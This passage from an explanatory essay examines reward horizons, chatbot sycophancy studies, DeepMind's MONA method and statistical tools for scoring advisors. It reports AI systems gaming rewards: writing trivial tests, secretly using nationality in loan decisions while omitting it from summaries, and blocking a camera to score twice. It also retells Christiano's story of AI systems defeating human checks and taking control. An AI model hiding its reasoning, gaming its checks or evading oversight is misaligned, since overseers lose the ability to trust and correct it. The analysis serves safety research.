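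Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, later sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend in sycophancy over time. This result doesn't isolate the effect of OpenAI's changes.

### Do people prefer flattery?

Experiments seem to conflict on whether people like flattering chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people talk to a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. Some used a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and others used one that didn't. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers asked about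 this straight after the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) let 500 people try three chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged users' views. Of these people, 54.6% preferred the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

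Conlon and Schwardmann found the opposite preference. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments, charitable giving and public policy, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to a version told to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also somewhat less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weaker.

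The results may differ because the experiments started from different levels of flattery. Cheng and colleagues compared roughly the usual amount with less, and Ibrahim and colleagues removed validating language from their neutral chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual amount with more. All three results would fit if people most like a level close to what current chatbots already provide. The topics also differed, and people may want more support when discussing a quarrel than when choosing investments.

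The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study was still sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's initial leaning. Even so, talking to it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, compared with no chatbot. On questions with correct answers, it improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the moderating effect but didn't leave people further apart than those who had no chatbot.

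This is good evidence that a flattering advisor can still be better than none, at least for decisions like these. Cheng and colleagues didn't test a group without a chatbot, so their results can't show whether the sycophantic version left people worse off than if they had asked nobody.

### What happens over the following weeks

If flattery appeals to people only briefly, collecting ratings for longer might be enough to expose it. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this over three weeks with 1,364 people, randomly assigning each to one of the three chatbots or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, many involving a questionable plan such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

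Throughout the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than users of the neutral chatbot, and they increasingly felt that it understood them. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot. The difference is small, and the researchers had labelled this measure as exploratory in advance. They found no reduction in the time people spent with others and no effect on emotional well-being. A developer who looked only at users' ratings of the chatbot would have seen no problem, even in week three.

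The appeal of a chatbot that acts like a friend may fade more quickly. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model to be more or less "relationship-seeking". The warmer versions used humour, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user, while the colder ones were formal. About 2,000 UK adults talked to their assigned version every weekday for four weeks.

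In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the warmer versions had fallen by 0.17 points a session and ratings of the colder ones had risen by 0.19. If those trends continued, the ratings would be equal around session 31, but the warmer versions' total score would stay higher for about another 30 sessions because of their earlier lead. This extrapolation is unreliable, since people may get used to both styles and the trends may level off.

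People who used the warmer versions were also sadder to lose access, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, though four weeks of conversations had no detectable benefit for their mental or social health. They didn't rate the warmer versions as more helpful, and helpfulness ratings were more stable than ratings of how engaging the chatbot was. Asking users whether the advice helped may give a better early score than asking whether they enjoyed the conversation. But this won't always work, since Ibrahim and colleagues' participants did rate the sycophantic chatbot as more helpful.

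Useful advice can also feel worse at first. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Immediately afterwards, people who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the control group. Two to three weeks later, the difference had disappeared. An evaluator who measured well-being only on the first day would have preferred the hobby chats, but one who measured it at the later date would have had no reason to prefer either.

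About 75% of the people who had discussed a problem with GPT-4o said they had followed its advice, but they were later no better off than those who had chatted about hobbies. Some may have overstated how much they changed. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed people's behaviour when that behaviour had real incentives attached.

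Other early benefits do last. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), people had one session with a chatbot designed to help them rethink their beliefs about a breakup. After a month, their average distress score had fallen by 9.8 points, compared with 7.3 in the control group. The chatbot's advantage was smaller than after a week but still statistically significant. This analysis was exploratory, and both averages cover only the 173 people who answered the one-month survey.

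Evidence over longer periods is much weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. Participants also chose for themselves whether to use a companion, so those whose lives were getting worse may have been more likely to keep using one.

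### Users who never find out

Waiting for users to see the results works only if they can recognise a bad result. Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to look for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

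The ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then regretted it, often because the words didn't sound like their own. Conversations with signs of this harm were rated much lower than average. Other users had adopted false beliefs, including conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or lost money as a result. These conversations were still rated above average, and most of the users who had acted on such beliefs expressed no regret.

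These comparisons can't show that the distortion caused the higher ratings, because users chose which conversations to rate and may have liked other things about them. The effect on training may also be smaller than the raw ratings suggest. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, the kind used in RLHF to predict people's judgements, by having it choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite harmful responses. Its choices were about as likely to be harmful as answers picked at random.

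But someone who still believes the conspiracy theory would probably rate the advice as favourably later as they did at first. Simulated hindsight could work better than waiting in such cases, because it can show the person judging the advice facts that the user would never have discovered. The simulator would have to get those facts right, and the judge would have to accept them.

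## How far ahead a training reward should look

Training rewards also have a scoring window, called the reward horizon, which is how long after an action its results still count toward the reward. Hindsight simulation lengthens a chatbot's reward horizon by showing judges an outcome before they rate the response. Researchers disagree about whether to lengthen the horizon for more capable systems. Some want rewards to cover more of an action's consequences, while others want training to ignore later results and have an overseer judge how promising each step looks.

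### The case for looking further ahead

A reward that covers six months will favour the factory advisor who skips maintenance. Counting more months is the obvious remedy.

Economic policy is a good test of this because its effects take several quarters to arrive. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, connected a language model to six simulated economies. On each turn, the model picks a policy, such as a change in interest rates, and the simulator moves forward one period. The reward depends on a loss, which is a weighted sum of the squared gaps between variables such as inflation and output and their targets.

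To test the reward separately from the model, Dubey and colleagues chose five actions by hand. They compared the loss (lower is better) over a short horizon with and without each action.

| Situation | Action | Size | Weights | Loss without it | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession | Rate cut | 0.05 | Standard | 216 | 219 |
| Recession | Rate cut | 0.50 | Standard | 216 | 248 |
| Stagflation | Rate rise | 0.05 | Inflation-focused | 334 | 333 |
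| Stagflation | Rate rise | 0.50 | Standard | 369 | 378 |
| Rising costs | Rate rise | 0.25 | Standard | 2,664 | 2,996 |

Four of the five actions made the short-run score worse, even though each is a plausible way to stabilise an economy in the long run. Dubey and colleagues call this a "reward-horizon inversion". A model trained on the short-run score could learn to do nothing, especially because the reward also penalises large actions.

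Dubey and colleagues warn that a worse short-run score doesn't show that an action is wrong over a longer period. But the test includes no long-run scores, so it doesn't show that any of these actions is right either. In the recession, the larger rate cut did about ten times as much damage as one a tenth of its size. This could mean that the benefits come later, or that cutting rates was a mistake in that simulator. They also say that the weights decide whether a rate rise helps under stagflation, but their two examples also differ in the size of the rise.

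Rescoring the same five actions after 4, 8 and 12 quarters would show whether the inversion is real. The researchers plan to train models with those horizons, but the results tables for trained models are still blank.

A longer horizon also makes it harder to work out which decision earned the reward. PPO, a common training algorithm, uses a second network to predict future reward, which lets it give different decisions different amounts of credit. The simpler GRPO compares the total rewards of several complete attempts and gives every decision in an attempt the same credit. Dubey and colleagues cite a study of text-based games in which a small model succeeded at the harder task 59% of the time with PPO and 2% with GRPO. A larger model succeeded 72% of the time with PPO and 36% with GRPO. So even a well-chosen horizon may be of little use if the training method can't identify which decisions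 earned late rewards.

### Short rewards and a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, make the opposite proposal. MONA, developed at Google DeepMind, stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". With ordinary reinforcement learning, training adjusts an agent's first action to maximise

r(1) + d·r(2) + d²·r(3) + …,

where r(t) is the reward at step t and d is the discount factor. MONA replaces everything after the first term with a single number:

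r(1) + a(1).

The first action is trained on r(1) + a(1), where a(1) is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The second action is trained on r(2) + a(2), and so on. In effect, each step has its own scoring window, and the overseer's approval, a, stands in for the value of what comes after that window.

The overseer can be a person, a model or a set of written rules. It can put a lot of work into the estimate, including commissioning research, but it mustn't check what the action led to.

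MONA is meant to prevent what Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking, in which several steps together produce a high reward for something the designers didn't want. Suppose an agent could do something at step 1 that would inflate its reward at step 5. Ordinary training reinforces the first action because it raises the later reward. With MONA, the action gets no extra reward unless the overseer thinks it is useful. The overseer doesn't have to recognise the action as harmful, which matters if future systems make plans that people can't follow.

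An agent trained on short-term rewards can still act with the long term in view. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would collect from the resulting situation, an agent trained perfectly on it does at least as well as that expert. If the approval reflects the best possible continuation, the agent behaves optimally. But success in both proofs is defined by the task's own reward, so the results are only as reassuring as that reward is accurate.

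### Three tests against ordinary training

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where they expected ordinary training to go wrong. Both methods used the same supervision, but only ordinary training let later rewards affect earlier steps.

In the first setting, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. For a sorting problem, its tests used lists that were already in order, so a program that returned its input unchanged passed every test. This model earned more reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. MONA training didn't encourage easy tests, because it didn't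 use the reward for passing them to train the test-writing step.

In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the "right" decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, so they penalised summaries that mentioned it. A right decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

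MONA reached roughly this limit. The model with ordinary training exceeded it, although its summaries almost never mentioned nationality. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, while the MONA model's didn't, so the ordinary model must have been using nationality. The penalty for mentioning nationality doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, because the results were much the same in an experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions instead.

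The third setting was a game on a 4-by-4 grid, in which an agent gets a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera is meant to end the game after the first box, but an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. The researchers tried reward horizons from one step to the full 50, and the agent blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. But when the overseer's estimates were inaccurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well.

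These are good tests of cause, since only one feature of the training differed. They are much weaker evidence of how often ordinary training goes wrong elsewhere, because the researchers designed the settings to make such failures visible. The researchers also told the model in the coding test to program badly, so it had room to improve. In a fourth setting, they expected agents with ordinary training to collude across a series of auctions, but the agents never did so consistently, which left nothing for MONA to prevent.

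### Keeping outcomes out of the approval

When an overseer tries to improve its estimate by checking how a step turns out, the model can be rewarded for influencing that outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision, then using the result as the approval for the summary. The model began using nationality again, because it could earn approval by writing summaries that influenced the copy's decision.

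For this reason, they argue against using hindsight feedback to train very capable systems. But hindsight simulation addresses a different problem. A chatbot can earn a good rating in a single step by giving a flattering or false answer, and Farquhar and colleagues say MONA can't prevent this. The agent still benefits from making each step look as good as possible to the overseer.

Farquhar, Lindner and Shah discuss the method in a blog post, also titled *MONA*. In the comments, a reader asked whether an agent trained to use a computer would learn actions that impress the judges but accomplish nothing. One of the authors replied that the overseer would sometimes approve a wrong click but could then approve going back, so the agent would be inefficient but not useless. The author also recommended showing the overseer the immediate result of each click. This slightly relaxes the rule against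 looking at outcomes but reduces simple mistakes.

### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA will usually earn less measured reward than one trained to maximise total reward. In the coding and loan tests this was an improvement, because the other agent's extra reward came from behaviour nobody wanted. It would be a loss where the reward is accurate and the best plan is hard to understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37" in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who agreed with them would have trained the system not to play it.

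We don't know how large this loss is on ordinary tasks. When another reader asked for tests on tasks that hadn't been chosen for being easy to exploit, the authors agreed that such tests would be useful but said the core team had moved on to other work. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems that existed then, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

Heath (2026) returned to the grid game in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using data released with the original study. In those data, agents with ordinary training exploited the camera 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath did not repeat the training runs, so these figures aren't an independent replication.

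Heath's new experiments replaced the original overseer, which had perfect foresight, with one that had to learn. The new overseer used one simple statistical model to predict the chance of intended behaviour and another to predict the chance of exploitation, and its approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent never exploited the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

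This is very weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that can hardly do the task may not be able to exploit it either. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and Heath ran most versions only once. Learning to predict exploitation also requires examples labelled as exploitation. This removes much of MONA's appeal, which is that nobody has to recognise the bad behaviour.

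### Two ways to choose the wrong plan

A third plan for the factory can show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose the factory spends 3 a month for three months changing how it records its profits. From month 4, this adds 10 a month to reported profit and nothing to real profit.

| Plan | Reported, 6 months | Reported, 12 months | Real, 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip maintenance | 60 | 30 | 30 |
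| Retrain staff | 12 | 48 | 48 |
| Change the records | 21 | 81 | −9 |

A six-month reward favours skipping maintenance. A twelve-month reward includes the repair bills, but it also gives changing the records time to raise reported profit, so it favours that plan instead. Retraining is the best plan over a year, but it doesn't lead in reported profit on any scoring date.

With MONA, an overseer who correctly forecasts the repair bills and the benefits of training would value skipping maintenance at 30 and retraining at 48. If the overseer sees no reason why changing the records would help the factory, that plan gets −9 and retraining wins. But if the overseer forgets the repair bills, skipping maintenance gets 60 and wins, as it did with the six-month reward.

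The choice between a longer horizon and the overseer's approval depends on whether the measurement or the overseer's foresight is less reliable, though in many real tasks neither is reliable. A longer horizon is better when harm is hard to predict but easy to measure once it arrives, and the system can't influence the measurement. Approval is better when an informed person can see the harm coming, or when the system helps produce the records used to judge it.

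A medium horizon can do worse than a short one. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91. The one-step agent does well because the action with the best immediate result also happens to be best overall. Extending the horizon all the way to the end of the task would never reduce the measured total.

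### Can people keep improving the measurement?

A supporter of long horizons could accept all this and propose better records. If someone later discovers that profits were false, the developer can correct the reward and add a large penalty. In a 2021 short story, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines a society that does this competently for years and still fails.

In the story, AI systems take over factories, investment and defence, and their decisions become too complicated for people to evaluate, so people judge them by results. Some early results turn out to be fake, including a quarterly report showing healthy revenue that the factory never had. People then extend the scoring window so that fraud discovered later counts against the system that committed it. They also add sensors and have auditors check other auditors.

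These measures work at first. The systems learn that a good report today isn't enough if an investigation next year will contradict it. But the training still penalises only harm that someone eventually reports, so as people add checks, the systems learn to avoid every kind of trouble that the checks would reveal. Meanwhile, AI systems come to design and run the checks, and people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. Eventually the checks fail without leaving any record, and people lose control.

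The argument doesn't depend on the length of the window. Waiting ten years instead of one helps only if the truth comes out during those ten years.

But several of its steps could fail. Training might not give the systems goals about reports, and Christiano mentions other goals it could produce, some of them also dangerous. People might also use AI to solve the problem while they still understand enough to check its work. He thought they would probably have more time for this and make more progress than they do in the story, and he expected a better outcome.

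Competition between AI systems might help too. A commenter asked why an inspector wouldn't earn a large reward by exposing the others. Christiano replied that this would work if people could understand the evidence, but that the dangerous plans in the story don't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out all their flaws. This is probably the story's most demanding assumption, because a plan to defeat every important check would have to be incomprehensible at every stage, and one simple piece of physical evidence might expose it.

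MONA's experiments support an early part of the argument, since ordinary training produced plans that raised the measured reward without doing what the designers wanted. They don't test whether repeated improvements to the checks would eventually stop working. To study that, researchers could have a team improve the measurement after each round of training and keep a reliable measure hidden from both the team and the agent.

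The story is also a problem for MONA, because an overseer who can't understand a factory's design can't give useful approval to the next change. A developer could limit its systems to plans that people understand, but in the story, countries are afraid to slow down because their rivals might not.

### Grading a forecaster's reasoning

In forecasting, developers might want a reward based on approval even when nobody can tamper with the outcome, because results can take months to arrive and a single result is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, 70% is the best forecast. But in the 30% of cases where the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 50% gets a better Brier score (0.25 against 0.49).

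Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, therefore trained forecasting agents without showing them any outcomes. The agent divides its research into segments and finishes each with a summary of its evidence and current probabilities. Another model, GLM-5.2, then grades the segment on five points:

- whether the searches looked for information that mattered
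- whether the evidence was reliable and relevant
- whether the reasoning separated facts from assumptions
- whether the probabilities had a sound basis
- whether the summary was accurate

The average gives a reward between 0 and 1, but a serious fault such as an invented fact makes the reward −1. Each grade trains only its own segment, so the method resembles MONA.

Chai and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to work in segments, then trained two versions of it with these grades, one using PPO and the other using GRPO.

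| Test | Before grading | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, Brier score | 0.192 | 0.151 | 0.176 |
| Polymarket-Sim, Brier score | 0.162 | 0.147 | 0.160 |
| FutureX, exact answers | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.9% |

The PPO version had a better Brier score than every other agent tested, including much larger models, on both ForecastBench and Polymarket-Sim. The human reference score on Polymarket-Sim was better, at 0.134.

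The gain on ForecastBench is probably real. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that detecting an advantage of 0.02 takes 350 settled forecasts, which implies that about 85 would be enough for one of 0.041, and this test had 229. PPO's 0.015 gain on Polymarket-Sim could easily be luck, because the same calculation calls for about 620 forecasts and that test had 126 questions. These comparisons are rough, because the estimate assumes a particular typical gap between forecasts and treats questions as independent.

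The main comparison doesn't include a version of the same model trained on outcomes, so the results are evidence that grading improved this model, but not that training on grades works better than training on outcomes. The ForecastBench results cover only questions that had settled by 16 September 2026, so they can't show whether the training helps with forecasts years ahead.

Chai and colleagues prove that replacing final outcomes with grades makes training less noisy without changing its average direction. The proof assumes that each grade matches, on average, the expected final reward at that point. If GLM-5.2 consistently grades some kind of reasoning too highly, training will push the agent towards it, with no outcomes to correct the mistake. The agent is then being trained to write research that GLM-5.2 grades highly.

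One of their own findings raises this concern. Across 150 attempts by leading agents at 30 live questions, attempts with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without. They take this as evidence that outcomes are a poor guide to reasoning. But it could also mean that some of the errors hardly matter for accuracy, in which case penalising them would be a poor way to improve forecasts. With only 30 questions, luck could also hide a real difference.

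After training, both versions wrote longer reasoning and updated their summaries more often. Chai and colleagues interpret this as more focused research, but the grader may just reward work that looks thorough. In a survey of 1,547 papers, Chen and colleagues found that step-by-step grades are replacing outcomes in both training and testing as tasks get longer. They warn that training and test grades can be based on the same mistaken idea of progress, so that a model improves on both without getting better at the task. Chai and colleagues avoided this by testing their agents on real outcomes. They could also use those outcomes to test the grader, by checking whether the forecasts it graded highly were more accurate.

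## Scores that hold up when the window changes

An evaluator who has to rank advisors before the late results arrive can, for example, publish the score for every window, close the window on a random date, add a closing value, or predict the late outcome from early measurements.

The two factory advisors from the first section show what each option does. A's plan (skipping maintenance) gains 10 a month for six months and then loses 5 a month. B's plan (retraining staff) loses 2 a month for three months and then gains 6 a month, and its running total passes A's in month 11. After two years, A's total is −30 and B's is 120.

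### Publishing the whole curve

The evaluator can report both running totals for every month and mark the point where they cross. A manager whose factory will close in eight months can then choose A, and one whose factory will stay open for years can choose B. But the evaluator has to follow both plans for two years to get these totals, and anyone who needs a single winner still has to pick a window.

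With real data, the curves also move by chance. If an evaluator tests each window separately, some will probably show a false winner, a problem that *Horizon confidence sets* also raises for forecasts. Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, proposed two tests that cover all horizons at once. Both use the difference between two forecasting methods' average errors at each horizon. The strict test checks whether one method is better at every horizon. The milder test checks whether it is better on a weighted average of horizons, so good results at some horizons can offset a bad result at another.

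The same idea works for advisors if scoring windows replace horizons and the evaluator has results from many factories. The strict test uses the smallest t-statistic across the windows. The milder test calculates one t-statistic from the weighted average of the gaps.

Quaedvlieg applied both tests to 170 US economic series to compare two ways of forecasting 2 to 24 months ahead. One method forecasts a month at a time and feeds each forecast into the next, and the other fits a separate model for each horizon. The strict test favoured the month-by-month method in about 20% of the series, and the milder test in 50% to 70%.

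Even 20% is probably too high. Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, showed that the strict test used the wrong threshold. Quaedvlieg had based it on how small the smallest t-statistic would be if the methods were equally good at every horizon. With many horizons, the smallest one would usually be negative by chance, so the threshold could fall below zero. In one series, the month-by-month method passed the test for being better at every horizon even though it had done worse at 24 months.

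But two methods can also tie at one horizon while one is far ahead at all the others. The smallest t-statistic then almost always comes from the tied horizon. With five independent horizons, Quaedvlieg's approach would put the threshold at about −0.12, and the test would produce a false winner 55% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Real horizons are correlated, which makes the error smaller. The correct threshold is the ordinary 1.645, however many horizons there are. When Monschang and colleagues applied it to four of the series, winners remained in only two, and only when the test covered a horizon of two months and nothing longer.

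The corrected test rarely produces a winner because the better method has to be clearly ahead at every horizon. Suppose a method really is better at five horizons, with an expected t-statistic of 2.5 at each. If the horizons are independent, it will pass at all five only about a third of the time.

B could never pass the strict test, even with unlimited data, because retraining costs money before it pays off. Any plan that starts with an investment would fail the same way against a plan to do nothing. Passing the strict test therefore supports a claim that one advisor is better whatever the date, but a much better advisor can fail it because a rival had a small early lead.

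The milder test gives a winner, but the winner depends on the weights. If every window from one month to N months counts equally, A wins when N is 17 or less, and B wins otherwise. Equal weights also favor early results, because the first month counts in every window and the last month counts in only one. With windows of 1 to 12 months, a gain of 1 in the first month offsets a loss of up to 12 in the last.

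### Closing on a random date

Suppose that at the end of each month the evaluator closes the window with probability 1 − d. The result for month t counts only if the window stayed open after each of the previous t − 1 months, which has probability d^(t−1). An advisor's expected score is therefore

r(1) + d·r(2) + d²·r(3) + …

This is the discounted total from the first section, where A and B tied at a d of about 0.874. The average window lasts 1/(1 − d) months, so A and B tie when the average is about 7.9 months. A has the higher expected score when the average is shorter, and B does when it is longer.

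A random closing date removes the last-day sprint because no day is known to be the last. On a known last day, an advisor gains by taking 1 now, however much it loses later. With a constant chance of closing, later losses always count for something, and they count as much in month 2 as in month 20. But advisors still gain by preferring early results. The manager in Stein's model could add 4 to this quarter's earnings at a cost of 6 in the next. With a random closing date, the manager would take this deal if 6d³ is less than 4. That happens when d is below 0.874, which is by coincidence the same threshold as before, or equivalently when the average window is shorter than 7.9 months.

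Drawing the closing date at random also makes any single score noisy. With d = 0.9, the average window is ten months and B's expected score is about 18 higher than A's. But there is a 65% chance that the window closes by month 10, and A leads on all of those dates. If the evaluator draws one date and gives a prize to the leader, A is still more likely to win until the average window reaches about 15 months. The evaluator should therefore make rewards proportional to the score and average over many draws.

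With d = 0.9, about 8% of windows would also be impractically long, lasting more than two years. The evaluator could instead pick an end date at random from months 6 to 18, each equally likely. B would lead by 18 on average, and no test would last longer than a year and a half. But an advisor whose window was still open in month 18 would know it was the last month and could sprint.

These results are mathematical and assume advisors that try to maximise their expected score. They don't show that a real trader or chatbot would stop sprinting. An experiment could test this by telling some advisors the closing date and others only the monthly chance of closing.

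### Adding a closing value

A closing value adds the results that are still to come. Let T be a date by which the effects of the advice are over, or no longer matter to the person who received it. If the window closes after H months, the correct closing value is

R(H) = r(H + 1) + … + r(T).

Adding the closing value to the score S(H) gives S(T), the total up to date T, for any H. Every window therefore ranks the advisors in their long-run order. An advisor also can't gain by delaying a loss until after the scoring date, because the closing value falls by the same amount.

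In practice the evaluator has to estimate R(H), but the estimate doesn't have to be very good. Suppose the factory scores both advisors at month 6 and cares about results up to month 24. A still has 18 months at −5 to come, or −90, and B has 18 months at 6, or 108. If the estimate captures a share s of each, the scores are

A: 60 − 90s  B: 12 + 108s.

B is ahead if s is more than 48/198, or about 24%. Month 6 is the hardest date for the estimate because A's lead is widest then. At month 10, capturing 3% of the remaining value would be enough. Ranking advisors who are closer together in the long run would require a much better estimate, because the order is only guaranteed to be correct if the errors for the two advisors differ by less than the true gap between them.

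A bad estimate can be worse than none. Suppose the evaluator assumes that each advisor's latest monthly result will continue for the remaining 18 months:

| Closing value at month 6 | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 12 |
| A quarter of the true remaining value | 37.5 | 39 |
| All of the true remaining value | −30 | 120 |
| Latest month repeated 18 times | 240 | 120 |

Extending the latest month raises A's lead from 48 to 120, but it also makes a sprint far more rewarding. An extra 1 in month 6 now adds 19 to the score, compared with 1 when there is no closing value.

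Advisors can exploit smaller errors by repeating whatever the estimate overvalues. If the evaluator counts each customer as worth $100 when the true figure is $60, an advisor can spend $80 to attract each new one. Every customer then adds $20 to the score but loses the company $20. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) calls cases like this "strong", meaning that pushing a measure higher leads to worse results on the true goal. Customer numbers and profits may have risen together in every past company, but as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, a positive correlation doesn't show that maximising one will maximise the other.

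The evaluator can reduce this risk by having someone independent make the estimate and keeping the exact formula private. Following some cases to month 24 would show which kinds of advice the estimate overvalues. This adds work and gives advisors more to dispute. Existing benchmarks use simple closing values, such as SMB Bench's reserve for lost customers, but their designers haven't compared these values with what the businesses would have earned afterwards.

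### Predicting the late outcome

Instead of asking someone to estimate the remaining value, an evaluator can learn from past cases how early measurements relate to late outcomes. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, describe how to combine several of these stand-in measures into one prediction:

1. Collect older records that contain both the early measures and the late outcome, and fit a model that predicts the outcome from the measures.
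2. Run a new experiment and record the same early measures.
3. Use the model to predict the late outcome for everyone in the experiment, then compare the average predictions for the two groups.

For the factory, suppose old records show that each unit of profit in the first six months goes with 3 units over two years. An index that used only early profit would predict 180 for A and 36 for B, so it would choose the wrong advisor. Now suppose a better index also subtracts 35 for each month of skipped maintenance and adds 28 for each month of staff training. It would predict 180 − 6 × 35 = −30 for A and 36 + 3 × 28 = 120 for B, which are the true totals. (These weights are invented to show the calculation.)

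The method depends on three assumptions. First, the two groups must be comparable, which random assignment ensures. Second, the early measures must capture every route by which the advice affects the late outcome. The profit-only index fails this condition because skipped maintenance wears out the machines without reducing early profit. Third, the relationship between the measures and the outcome must be the same in the old records and the new experiment.

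Old records can also mislead when something else affects both the early measures and the outcome. People with a lot of free time may use an app more this week and also keep using it longer. An index based on their records would overstate the benefit of persuading others to use it more. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that a change could raise early use while driving people away in the long run.

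### A nine-year outcome from eighteen months

Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. In Riverside, the programme randomly assigned 4,405 people to get help and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the help raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points (standard error 1.2).

The researchers then treated the late results from Riverside as unknown. They fitted the index to records of 13,725 people from three other places in California, using early employment, earnings and welfare payments. The table compares the index's predictions with the average effect on employment so far, both in percentage points.

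| Quarters of data | Average effect so far | Index's nine-year prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 11.0 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true effect of 6.4, while the simple average was nearly twice that. The average took more than six years to come within two standard errors of the true effect.

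This is good evidence that an index can correct for early gains that fade. But the index was badly wrong with only one or two quarters of data, and in a new trial nobody would know that six quarters were enough. Riverside also encouraged people to take any job quickly, so its effects showed up early in the employment records the index used. A programme that spent its first year teaching skills would be a harder test. Athey and colleagues recommend building a library of indices that have matched late results in several studies.

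### When an index breaks

The index can fail without warning. In *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?*, Chen (2026) took data from a real email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, hid some of the purchase records at random, and used early signals to predict the campaign's effect on purchases. The index was wrong by 24.9%, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7.2% of the time. A check designed to detect such problems raised a warning in 11% of trials.

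Early measures become less reliable when people start to optimise them. An advisor scored with the invented factory index could recommend training that teaches nothing. Each month of training would reduce profit by 2, which lowers the prediction by 6, but the training itself would add 28. The advisor's score would rise by 22 while the factory lost money. Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks may predict purchases when the old ads were informative, but a misleading ad can get many clicks without selling anything. They suggest adding time spent on the website as a second measure, which helps until advertisers find a way to raise that too.

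Replacing an early outcome with a prediction of the long-term one can improve decisions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that a predictive index gave about the same estimate of the effect after one month as actual revenue did after 18 months. Choosing whom to target by their revenue over the first one to six months was not detectably better than the existing approach.

Chen recommends correcting the index with outcomes that have already arrived. In many experiments people join at different times, so the evaluator knows the late results for some of them before having to decide. The corrected estimate starts from the real effect in this early group. It then adds the difference between the index's prediction for everyone and its prediction for the early group, multiplied by a weight that depends on how useful the predictions are.

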